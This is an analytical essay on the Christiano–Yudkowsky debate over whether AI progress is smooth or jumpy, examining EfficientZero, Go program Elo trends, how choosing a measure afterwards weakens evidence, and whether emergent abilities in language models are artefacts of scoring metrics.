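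On September 24, Christiano offered a more specific test of his view. He said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on compute, and that such jumps would surprise him more as the field grew. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Christiano looked up the original paper and found that the transformer seemed to have cut the compute needed for translation about a hundredfold for English to German and tenfold for English to French. He counted both this and AlphaFold as evidence against his view, but didn't expect such large gains to continue. He said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind beat Google's other AI laboratory by a factor of ten in translation the following year.

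This was the sort of commitment Yudkowsky had been asking for, with a field, a quantity and a date. He and Christiano also eventually put probabilities on AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Christiano published them in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. But Christiano expected disputes over cases they hadn't fixed in advance. Yudkowsky would point to an impressive result, Christiano would say that it fitted an older trend, and Yudkowsky would reply that nobody had been measuring that trend and Christiano couldn't make one up in retrospect.

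### EfficientZero

A similar case came up about six weeks later, on November 3, when Yudkowsky mentioned EfficientZero, a new program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. In the transcript from Christiano and Yudkowsky, he said that if the result was true, it struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 20 billion frames. A version that replayed past frames had trained on 200 million, still two thousand times as many as EfficientZero. But MuZero had also reached higher scores, and Yudkowsky said he didn't know how many frames it would have needed to match EfficientZero's.

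The size of the advance depended heavily on the unit used to measure it. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, calculated from the paper's front page that EfficientZero's average scores were 2.7 or 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought this was meaningless and wanted to know how many frames the older program would need to catch up. Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit. The writer Gwern extended a line on a graph and guessed that the more sample-efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames. Yudkowsky asked the paper's first author, who said the team hadn't tested this systematically.

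Christiano thought the true gain was probably somewhat more than fourfold, but he didn't find even that shocking. He guessed that MuZero had been about twice as efficient as the best program of the year before, which had perhaps been four times as efficient as its predecessor. On those numbers, AI Impacts' formula puts a fourfold step only about four months ahead of trend. A hundredfold step would have been nearly three and a half years ahead, still well short of the group's ten-year threshold.

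He also thought the record had been easy to beat. A small academic group held it with SPR, a program that was better than MuZero at learning to predict the game but, unlike MuZero, didn't search ahead. EfficientZero more or less combined the two approaches. Few people were working on programs that learn Atari games this quickly, so Christiano's view gave no strong reason to expect smooth progress there.

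Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, asked whether that neglect was a problem for Christiano. If DeepMind considered both Atari and efficient learning important for reaching general AI, Ngo asked, why hadn't it invested more? Christiano replied that learning a single game absurdly quickly was one of the less interesting problems one could set with Atari.

Yudkowsky's better objection was that if they could learn little about Christiano's view from a leap in an unprofitable area, they should also learn little from smooth progress in one. In October, Yudkowsky himself had posted a graph of such progress as slight evidence for Christiano. Christiano replied that most things people work on a lot improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance, but he didn't explain why only the smooth cases should count.

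Neither of them had named Atari frames as a measure beforehand. Cotra had come closest on September 21, when she said it would be an upward break if a small model had learned how to learn video games and could then pick up a new one in a couple of hours. But EfficientZero had no such general skill, and Cotra said her example wasn't a prediction of Yudkowsky's.

By Christiano's own standard, neither man could claim to have predicted the EfficientZero result. Yudkowsky picked it after publication because it looked dramatic, and later admitted he had forgotten that papers tend to exaggerate their results. Christiano also assembled his sequence of yearly gains afterwards, from guesses. He had said in September that big jumps happen where few people work, but hadn't said whether this part of Atari counted. His fourfold limit didn't settle the matter either, because it applied to compute, not frames.

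Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked why the argument hadn't stopped once the estimated improvement fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky said he had first assumed an improvement of ten to a hundred times, and agreed that fourfold over two years was a normal speed for software and no challenge to Christiano. On November 26, Christiano pointed out that the gain now looked much smaller than Yudkowsky had believed, that DeepMind had published similar results just after their discussion, and that DeepMind hadn't seemed to care much about the measure. Yudkowsky replied, "you win a Bayes point", meaning this was slight evidence for Christiano's view.

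But Yudkowsky also argued that even jumpy progress looks slow almost all the time. If he was right about AI, Christiano should win small points in most weeks and Yudkowsky should win back more once every year or two, so they would have to judge many cases over time. Christiano agreed, and had already asked that anyone who counted EfficientZero against him also count all the papers that showed only modest progress.

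## Computer Go and the effect of choosing a measure afterwards

Go is the one case that Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about using numbers that others can check. Programmers had recorded the strength of Go programs for decades before DeepMind built AlphaGo, and DeepMind published ratings for its own programs and for older ones. Even so, Christiano's estimate of how far ahead of the trend DeepMind was rose from five or six years to about ten during one conversation.

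### One stone a year

Amateur Go players hold kyu ranks, which count down towards 1 as a player improves, and then dan ranks, which count up. One amateur rank is worth roughly one stone of handicap, or one free move at the start. Professionals have their own dan ranks, which are closer together in strength.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and Christiano used her figure. Her longest series relied on guesses by David Fotland, the author of a successful Go program, and by contributors to an online Go encyclopedia. Fotland warned that the early figures were poor because programs rarely played in human tournaments. Her better data came from KGS, an online Go server, where a version of the program Zen gained close to one dan a year from 2009.

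Grace also used the Ing Challenges, in which the year's winning program played strong teenagers for prizes that grew as its handicap shrank. The programs improved by a little under one stone a year on average. But the record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another point it didn't change for three years. Although one stone a year describes the three decades fairly well, it is a poor guide to how much programs improved in any particular year.

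Christiano answered the charge of hindsight by saying that his graph dated from 2014. It was slightly older, since MIRI released Grace's report on August 2, 2013, more than two years before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. So nobody could have picked stones as the unit in order to make AlphaGo look ordinary. But to add DeepMind's results to the old line in 2021, Christiano still had to decide which older program to compare them with, what year to give it, and how much of the gain to attribute to faster computers.

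### From six years to ten

In the September 21 transcript from Christiano and colleagues, Christiano first compared Go programs in stones. He put the best programs of 2012 at 4 or 5 amateur dan, and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four or five stones above them. DeepMind's best later system, which he called AlphaZero, was about eight stones stronger again. He estimated that this put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. He attributed about three of those stones to computing power and arrived at a lead of five or six years.

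When Yudkowsky questioned the unit, Christiano redid the calculation in Elo. DeepMind treats 230 points as one stone, and he thought the old rate of progress was closer to 200 points a year. He put DeepMind's best system about 3,200 points above the 2012 program, so it had made sixteen years of progress in five and was eleven years ahead. He lowered this to seven to nine years to account for hardware and for ratings he thought were inflated, but said his overall best guess was probably ten.

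DeepMind's papers support the calculation, though Christiano had a name and a date wrong. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) rated AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself, at 5,185. (AlphaZero is a later program that also plays chess.) *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) had earlier rated Crazy Stone, the strongest of the older programs, at 1,929. The gap is 3,256 points, or 16.3 years at Christiano's rate. The two ratings come from different tournaments, but the first AlphaGo scored 3,140 in one and 3,144 in the other, so the scales seem to match.

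The date makes more difference. Silver and colleagues tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. Counting from 2015, AlphaGo Zero made sixteen years of progress in about two, which put it fourteen years ahead. Christiano's figure of eleven years is right only if the best programs were already that strong in 2012, and they probably weren't quite. Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan on KGS, and if the 2012 programs were one or two ranks weaker, counting from 2012 also gives a lead of twelve to fourteen years.

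Changing the unit did not by itself affect the result, because Christiano treated a stone as a fixed number of Elo points. His first figure was low mainly because he had subtracted three years to account for computing power, and his second was higher partly because he assumed a slower earlier rate of progress. Yudkowsky was still right to press the point, since the second figure was nearly double the first.

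When Silver and colleagues gave the older programs a four-stone handicap, Crazy Stone's rating rose by 597 points, Zen's by 525 and Pachi's by 458. Four real handicap stones were therefore worth between 2 and 2.6 of Christiano's stones, depending on the program.

### Hardware and the size of each step

The allowance for hardware is the least certain part of the calculation. Silver and colleagues ran the first AlphaGo on several sets of machines. Its rating was 2,181 with one GPU (a chip well suited to running neural networks), 2,890 with eight, and 3,168 with 280 GPUs and far more ordinary processors. Depending on the hardware, the same program was between about 250 and 1,240 points better than Crazy Stone, which is between one and six years of progress. The comparison is rough because Crazy Stone had more time per move in its own test and used no GPUs.

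According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero played on a single machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had used 48. Hardware also contributed to the old trend, and Grace thought faster computers could account for around half of the progress in Go. Christiano's subtraction is therefore fair only if his three stones cover only the hardware DeepMind had beyond what Go programmers would normally have gained. An analyst who removed all the hardware from AlphaGo Zero's gain would have to remove it from the old trend too. Halving the old rate to 100 points a year and subtracting three stones from the gain would put AlphaGo Zero about 21 years ahead of 2012. This would nearly double its lead, whereas subtracting the stones alone would shrink it.

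Ratings get less reliable as the gap in strength between players widens. The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. If those opponents had all been equally strong, that score would imply a lead of about 1,080 points. One more defeat would have cut the lead to about 960, a difference of more than half a year of progress. Christiano also thought that ratings based on games between closely related programs exaggerate the differences among the strongest players.

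AI Impacts didn't include Go in its 21 case studies, but its formula for trend breaks is easy to apply to Go. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 in online games.

| Step | Elo gained | Worth at 200 points a year | Time taken | Trend break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (2015) to the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui (October 2015) | 1,215 | 6.1 years | under a year | 5 to 6 years |
| to the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol (March 2016) | 595 | 3.0 years | 5 months | 2.6 years |
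| to AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 1,119 | 5.6 years | 10 months | 4.8 years |
| to AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 327 | 1.6 years | 9 months | 0.9 years |

No single step reaches ten years, the minimum AI Impacts counts. Someone who checked Go only in 2015 and at the end of 2017 would report one break of fourteen years, while someone who logged every version as it appeared could report no moderate or large breaks. Neither would have made an arithmetical mistake, but the first description is better here because the steps came so close together and all went in the same direction.

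A writer can choose the time axis just as freely. Silver and colleagues plotted AlphaGo Zero's rating against hours of training and reported that "learning progressed smoothly throughout". On that graph the program took 36 hours to pass the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, without a jump. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimated that programs took more than thirty years to get from the level of a human beginner to above the best humans. By that measure progress in Go was slow, although DeepMind's programs gained over 3,000 rating points in the last two or three years of that period.

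### What each of them can claim

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a victory over a professional to be at least a decade away. That was what experts expected, but the trend implied an earlier date. Fan Hui was rated 2,908, about 980 points above Crazy Stone, so a program improving by 200 points a year would have caught him around 2020. This lends some support to Christiano's earlier complaint that DeepMind's marketing could always find an expert with a really bad forecast.

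Christiano's claim that DeepMind was only slightly ahead of schedule in beating the best humans was weaker. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an article Miles Brundage published the day before the match with Lee Sedol, put Lee's rating at roughly 3,500. On the old trend, programs would have reached that level in about 2023, but AlphaGo reached it in 2016. Christiano admitted later in the conversation that he had understated this part of the gap.

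At least one person had extrapolated the trend beforehand. Brundage reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend line for Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counted as off by one year. That was a success for trend extrapolation, but progress then slowed, and Brundage thought that anyone extrapolating again in about 2015 would have predicted a later date. Yamashita's date was nearly right because DeepMind made up for several slow years at once.

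Brundage also listed reasons not to be too impressed by AlphaGo. It had a team of 15 to 20 people, while most Go programs had one or two, and it used far more hardware. Facebook's researchers had improved their own Go program by two or three dan in a few months using neural networks. These facts fit Christiano's view that big jumps happen where few people have tried hard. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if AI's work on improving AI went the way AlphaZero had, it would happen extremely fast, but he thought AI research would look more like a large industry than like computer Go.

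Go supports Yudkowsky's case more than his remark about hindsight suggests. On the measure he called obvious, progress jumped about a decade ahead of a thirty-year trend. In a passage from Issa Rice's wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he pointed out that AlphaGo contained few new ideas, yet its technical ancestors "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". A jump in performance itself is evidence against Christiano's view.

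But Go is one game, and Yudkowsky brought it up after AlphaGo had won. Chess ratings rose much more steadily and would have supported a different conclusion. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports one notable break, in 2008, equal to about four years of progress. People who know both histories can choose the game that supports their view.

### Any rising curve can be made straight

Suppose a program scores 10, 12, 13, 90 and 95 in five successive years. Most people would call the fourth year a jump. We could define a new scale on which 10 counts as 1, 12 as 2, 13 as 3, 90 as 4 and 95 as 5, and interpolate between those values. The new scale ranks every program in the same order as the old one, but the scores now rise by exactly one unit a year.

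Choosing the scale afterwards can make any series that keeps rising look smooth. If we replace each recorded value with the date on which somebody first reached it, the graph of the new score against time is a straight line. A different scale can also make a steady rise look like a sudden jump, so the claim that progress was smooth means nothing until someone specifies the scale.

*Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a blog post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, argued from the steady climb of chess ratings that exponential improvements in computers and algorithms sometimes produce less than exponential improvements in performance. Some readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in quality. Both descriptions are accurate, but they use different measures. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, and each 50 points raises the odds of beating a fixed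 opponent by about a third, so the rating grows linearly while the odds grow exponentially.

AlphaGo Zero's lead over Crazy Stone is about 140 million to one on the odds scale. Nobody could play enough games to check that, and it is unclear what being 140 million times better at Go would mean. Elo seems more natural, but mostly because people are used to it.

Grace had noticed the general problem in 2013, writing that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other. She thought the most intuitive scale was often the wrong one. Progress in machine translation seemed to be slowing when she measured it in percentage points of accuracy, but a point gained at 90% probably adds more to a translator's usefulness than a point gained at 30%. The same problem arises with the rules people use to score language models.

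A scale is not arbitrary if it is tied to something outside the data, and it then can't be freely adjusted to fit the next result. Elo is tied to winning chances, since a 200-point difference should mean the same chances anywhere on the scale. Other scales could be tied to money or hours of human work. Grace suggested that anyone asking whether self-improvement will accelerate should measure the output of the process on the same scale as its input. None of these is the one correct scale, and each answers a different question.

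### The best of twenty graphs

A simple example with two possible worlds can show how much choosing a measure afterwards weakens the evidence for smooth progress. Any given measure of AI progress has an 80% chance of looking smooth in the smooth world and a 20% chance in the jumpy world, perhaps because the jumps missed that measure or the data are too sparse to reveal them.

If somebody names one measure beforehand, it is four times as likely to turn out smooth in the smooth world as in the jumpy one. A person who thought the two worlds equally likely should therefore give the smooth world a probability of 80% after seeing a smooth result.

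Somebody else waits for the results, looks through twenty independent measures and publishes the smoothest. In the jumpy world the chance of finding at least one smooth measure is

1 − 0.8^20 = 98.8%

In the smooth world, the probability is practically 100%. The published graph therefore favours the smooth world by about 1.01 to 1, so a person who gave that world a 50% probability should raise it to 50.3%. The two graphs may look identical.

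| Measures searched | Chance of a smooth one, jumpy world | Chance of a smooth one, smooth world | What the graph is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 36% | 96% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 67% | almost 100% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 98.8% | almost 100% | 1.01 to 1 |

A graph provides a third less evidence if the writer looked at even two measures before choosing one. Readers usually don't know how many measures the writer looked at, so how much to trust the graph depends partly on a guess about the writer's habits.

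Searching through the measures and publishing only the best graph hides how many of them were smooth. If the second person had reported that 16 of the 20 were smooth, the evidence would have favoured the smooth world by nearly 17 million to 1. If only 4 were smooth, it would have favoured the jumpy world by the same odds.

Those huge odds depend on the twenty measures being independent. Measures of AI progress are not independent, because most of the scores come from the same models, trained on the same chips. If all twenty measures always agreed, they would amount to one measure, and the smoothest graph would still be worth 4 to 1 because choosing it from the twenty would make no difference.

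Real measures are partly correlated. Suppose the twenty fall into four independent groups of five, and all the measures in a group agree. The best graph found by searching then favors smooth progress by about 1.7 to 1, so searching weakens the evidence less than it would if the measures were independent. But correlation also weakens the evidence from reporting all twenty. Fifteen smooth measures out of twenty would favor smooth progress by about a million to one if they were independent, but by only 16 to 1 if they make up three of the four groups. A long list of benchmarks that all rose steadily may provide little more evidence than two or three of them.

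Grace's report includes an example of how choosing test problems afterwards can mislead. Programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values for the variables in a logical formula that make it true, improved by 5–15% a year in regular competitions, depending on the type of problem. Progress seemed significantly faster in surveys that used problems chosen after the fact. Grace concluded that people should rely more on assessments planned before the results are known.

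### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for accommodating it, which means fitting a result already known. The data and the theory can be the same in both cases, so it is unclear why the order should matter. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in their 2004 paper *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argued that it matters indirectly. People who already have the results can overfit by adding adjustable parts to a theory until it matches chance features of the data as well as the real pattern. An overfitted theory does badly on new data, so a successful prediction is a sign that the forecaster avoided overfitting.

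On their account, prediction has no special value in itself. If readers can check for themselves that a theory is simple and leaves little room for adjustment, knowing when it was proposed adds little. So a graph drawn in hindsight can still have value. A straight line through every yearly record, in a standard unit, leaves much less room for adjustment than a curve with a different slope for each decade and a correction for team size.

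Grace drew her trend line for computer Go in 2013, without knowing about AlphaGo, and the prediction it implied was wrong by a wide margin. Brundage suggested in 2016 that AlphaGo might still have been on an "appropriately-adjusted trend" after allowing for its hardware, data and staff. He may be right, but he also said that almost nobody modelled such trends rigorously. Unless the formula for these adjustments was set before the event, each one adds another way to make the trend fit the result.

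Brundage did make one adjustment in advance. The day before the match with Lee Sedol, he extrapolated from DeepMind's results on hardware and estimated that more computing time alone might bring AlphaGo to about 3,500, near Lee's level. The version that won turned out to be rated 3,739. Brundage had also warned that DeepMind was improving the program in other ways, so it's unclear from the result how much of the gain came from computing time. But he made a numerical forecast that could have proved wrong, and it deserves more weight than the adjustments he only described.

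*The Garden of Forking Paths*, a 2013 paper by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, explains why the problem can arise even when nobody searches through analyses for a good result. A researcher may run a single analysis and report it honestly. But if the data had come out differently, the same researcher would have found a different analysis natural, perhaps a comparison within one subgroup or with one outlier removed. The problem depends on how many analyses could have led to a publishable result, including those the researcher never ran.

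For example, an analyst plots Elo against time, sees a straight line and reports smooth progress. If the graph had shown a jump, the analyst would have thought it only fair to correct for hardware before drawing a conclusion. In the jumpy world, the first graph has a 20% chance of looking smooth, and if it doesn't, the corrected one might have another 20% chance. The total chance of reporting smooth progress is then 36%, the same as for two measures in the table above, even though the analyst drew only one graph. People acting in complete good faith could therefore make the error Yudkowsky complained of.

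### Searching for jumps

All of this applies equally to people who look for sudden progress. If each of twenty measures has a 20% chance of showing a jump even when progress is smooth, someone who checks them all will find at least one jump 98.8% of the time. One unusual data point is also enough to produce a jump, whereas a record looks smooth only if every point stays close to the trend.

AI Impacts, which deliberately looked for likely jumps, also preferred measures for which it could find data. It counted 88 breaks of ten years or more, but judged only 20 robust. The results depended partly on the choice of measure. Rouen Cathedral was shorter than the tallest structure built by then, yet it counts as more than a century ahead of the trend for freestanding structures still standing at the time. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever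 built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest then standing. AI Impacts found no break above ten years in land speed records when it fitted one straight line to all of them, but found four when it split them into several lines.

The 2008 break in chess has a similar weakness. Grace noticed that the Swedish rating list moved to faster computers at about the time a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The faster computers raised the average program's rating by 120 points. At 50 points a year, that is more than two years of apparent progress without any improvement in software. Other rating lists also rose sharply around then without changing their hardware, so part of the jump was probably real.

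### Fixing the choices or reporting them all

The surest protection against choosing a measure afterwards is to state publicly, before the results exist, the metric, its scale, which systems count, the time window, and how large a departure from the trend counts as a jump. For Go, someone in 2013 could have taken that year's best program as a starting point and drawn a line rising by 200 Elo points a year. They could then have predicted that the highest rating of any program, on any hardware and at five seconds a move, would stay within 600 points (three years' progress) of that line until the end of 2017. AlphaGo would have broken that prediction, and nobody could have excused the failure by pointing to DeepMind's chips or the size of its team. Someone who thought those factors should matter could have made a different prediction, but would have had to say in advance how much they mattered.

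A forecaster who commits to a measure in advance may pick one that later turns out to be silly, or one that stops working when programs become too strong to rate. This also can't be done for anything that has already happened.

For past events, the best substitute for choosing a measure in advance is to report the results under every reasonable measure. This is still necessary, as it was in 2021. Recent estimates differ, for example, on how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance. A widely cited 2024 paper estimated a roughly threefold reduction each year, using data for 2012–2023 that covered only the first, largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual reduction for 2023–2025, including later training and fitting a line through the most efficient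 models. One year of progress at the newer rate equals between two and a half and nearly four years at the older one. A reader who saw only one of these estimates would not know how much it depended on the years, the models and the definition.

The same can be done for AlphaGo Zero. Two reasonable starting dates, two old rates (Christiano's 200 points a year, or one full stone of 230) and two ways of treating hardware give eight answers, in years ahead of trend:

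| Starting date and old rate | No allowance for hardware | Three years off for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, 200 points a year | 11 | 8 |
| 2012, 230 points a year | 9 | 6 |
| 2015, 200 points a year | 14 | 11 |
| 2015, 230 points a year | 12 | 9 |

Removing hardware from the old trend too would add a column of larger numbers. AlphaGo Zero was at least six years ahead on all of these choices, so it's hard to maintain that Go stayed on its trend. But only four of the eight leads exceed ten years, so Go would count as a jump in AI Impacts' survey on just half of them.

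## Sudden abilities in language models and how they are scored

When Yudkowsky asked for a measure that captured the change people had felt between GPT-2 and GPT-3, Christiano suggested discussing a particular application. He also pointed out that a hundredfold increase in spending is a lot more money. Researchers already had one measure, loss, that changed smoothly across steps like this. They also had scores on hundreds of tasks, some of which stayed near zero through several model sizes and then rose sharply.

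### Loss and scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on the token that actually comes next is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave that token)

and researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that gives the right token a 10% chance has a loss of about 2.3. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

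A scaling law is a formula relating loss to the size of the training run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used one, which in simpler letters is

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Researchers estimate the other five quantities from their own training runs. E is a floor on the loss that scaling cannot remove. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. If developers divide compute well between parameters and tokens, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion each time they multiply compute by ten. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that researchers had followed such curves across more than seven orders of magnitude.

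An invented model has a loss of 2.5 and a floor of 1.5, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above the floor. The next two models will have losses of 2.30 and 2.14, which a forecaster could predict years ahead. But this hundredfold increase in compute only raises the typical probability of the right token from about 8% to 12%, and nobody could tell from those two numbers which tasks only the larger model can do, which is roughly what Yudkowsky was complaining about.

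For loss itself, researchers have met Christiano's demand for advance predictions. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle-physics data, then trained five larger ones with up to 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

Forecasters have had more trouble with language. A widely used law from 2020 implied that parameters should grow much faster than data, but a 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues write that early language models were under-trained as a result. They also found that the law can fail to appear in small models if researchers tune the training settings carelessly. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't fit a reliable law. They got a rough one with 64 combinations and an accurate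 one with 256. The smooth curve therefore describes the best run at each size, which researchers have to search for. Using the best run is legitimate because researchers can adopt that rule beforehand, but a curve through ordinary runs could look much messier.

### Abilities that appear late

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a graph, the score stays near chance until the model reaches some scale, and then rises well above chance. Nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores, because those scores were nearly flat.

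Their examples came from the models of 2020 to 2022. GPT-3 scored almost nothing on three-digit addition and subtraction until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. Four- and five-digit problems required 175 billion parameters and about 13 times as much compute. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at around 10^22 operations, but much better at 3 to 5 × 10^23. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps also counted as emergent, because it beat asking for the answer directly only in models trained with about 10^23 operations.

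Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how badly people could misread a flat score. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size. Its developers suggested that its basic design might be the cause and proposed training a different kind of model. Google then scaled PaLM, a model of much the same design, to 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance. This supports Yudkowsky's view that experts could foresee little from a benchmark. It also fits Christiano's belief that the main ingredients already existed and needed more compute.

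The size thresholds for these abilities also changed. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and Google's LaMDA (137 billion) scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion did better, perhaps because of better training data. One group found that training on written instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another soon made it work at 11 billion. A threshold therefore depends on how the models were built, and a forecaster who treats it as fixed will probably expect the ability too late.

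### Thirty tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a correct answer is 30 tokens long, and that the examiner gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent of one another, then

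chance that the whole answer is right = *p*^30

| Chance each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens expected | Chance the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of mistakes, but the change in the last column is easy to miss. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds only four percentage points per token, yet the score rises by more than fifty points. A short test makes early progress even harder to see. A model with a 0.1% chance of getting each answer right will probably score zero on a hundred questions, and its developers may conclude that it can't do the task at all.

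Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes aren't independent. In a long addition, for example, one missed carry can spoil several digits. But they thought the approximation was close enough to produce curves like the published ones, and they tested it in several ways.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. Performance improved smoothly with size when the same answers were scored by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer. With many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the original all-or-nothing score.

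Schaeffer and colleagues could not query the other companies' models, so they looked at published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Possible emergence appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match with the right answer and the other giving full marks or none for a multiple-choice question. That percentage would mean more alongside the share of all results that used those two metrics, since a metric that is used more often will tend to show more emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues do note that BIG-Bench often scored a task in several ways. They also took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped and applied the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities,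 and the jumps disappeared.

Finally, they created apparent jumps in ability by changing how networks were scored. They trained small networks to reproduce photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as reproduced only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar jump by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row.

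An analyst can straighten any rising curve by choosing its scale, and the same is true of scores from real models. This weakens the claim that a sudden rise on a benchmark means a sudden change inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some apparent jumps would probably occur by chance. But this doesn't show that progress was smooth in whatever sense matters, because the people who removed the jumps also chose their metrics.

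Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious. It applies this explanation to some earlier claims of emergent abilities and explicitly leaves open whether language models can have them.

### Why the smooth score may not settle it

One reply is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. If a payment instruction contains 30 tokens and 29 are right, the money may go to the wrong account. A user who sees a model go from 21% to 74% correct has seen a large change, and could reasonably call it sudden even though the number of wrong tokens fell gradually. The same arithmetic applies to longer jobs in which one failed step ends the attempt, such as a network attack. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they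 knew of no study of whether people's judgements of quality have such thresholds.

If the correct sum is 4,217 and each digit is a token, token edit distance gives 4,218 and 9,217 the same score, although one is off by 1 and the other by 5,000. The metric is smooth and is a fair way to detect that a small model has learned something about addition, but it is unsuitable for accounting, where the size of an error matters.

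Another reply is that some jumps remain after the metric changes. Wei and colleagues had themselves suggested in 2022 that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six emergent tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought the scoring method was at best part of the explanation, since many emergent tasks were multiple-choice and didn't require a long string of correct tokens.

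*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this directly. It tracked models' performance during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese, and plotted it against loss. Whether performance was scored by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, or the Brier score, it stayed roughly flat until loss fell below a certain level and then improved. So the Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps, didn't remove these thresholds. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, researchers have since seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside networks during single training runs. It is still unclear which of the changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms.

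A third reply, the closest to Yudkowsky's original charge, is that Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth measure in 2023, when GPT-3's answers already existed and researchers knew which tasks had jumped. Finding a gradual measure afterwards shows only that the ability had precursors, as Yudkowsky expected. To show that the jump was predictable, someone would have to use the gradual measure on small models to correctly predict when the useful score would rise. Wei and colleagues had looked at loss on the emergent tasks and said it didn't let them predict the scale at which the jump would come.

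The table shows roughly how accurate such a forecast must be. A forecaster who expects the next model to get 95% of tokens right will predict a score of 21%. If the true figure is 97%, the model will score 40%. An error of two percentage points on the smooth measure therefore makes the forecast of the useful one too low by almost half.

### From loss to test scores

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why such forecasts so often fail, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely models' scores followed training compute at every stage of converting the models' probabilities into a final score.

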